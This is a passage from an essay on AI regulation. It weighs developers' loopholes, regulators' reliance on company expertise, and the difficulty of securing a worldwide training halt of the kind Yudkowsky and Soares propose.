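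Developers may evade rules whether or not they helped write them, for example by keeping a model for internal use or moving training abroad. If they did help, their advice could make the loopholes larger. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking developers for facts about their systems while leaving the choice of rules to people who don't work for them.

Lack of expertise is a stronger objection when the rules are complicated. Much of the knowledge about how the newest models behave in training exists only inside the companies, and California's complaint about unanswered questions shows how much a regulator can depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a halt needs experts on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance more than experts on building AI. They are probably right about a halt, which requires an authority to find large computing facilities and make sure that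 nobody is training on them. A rule that lets training continue under good safeguards depends more on expertise in building AI, because someone has to judge the safeguards.

Competition from abroad is the hardest problem for a national law. If one country stops its developers, those elsewhere can carry on, and the country may lose influence over how they do it. The paper acknowledges this and therefore calls for a worldwide halt. But each government would have to get the agreement through its own legislature, ministries and armed forces, and some of these bodies would have reasons to refuse. The plan would end the companies' veto but leave every major government able to block the halt.
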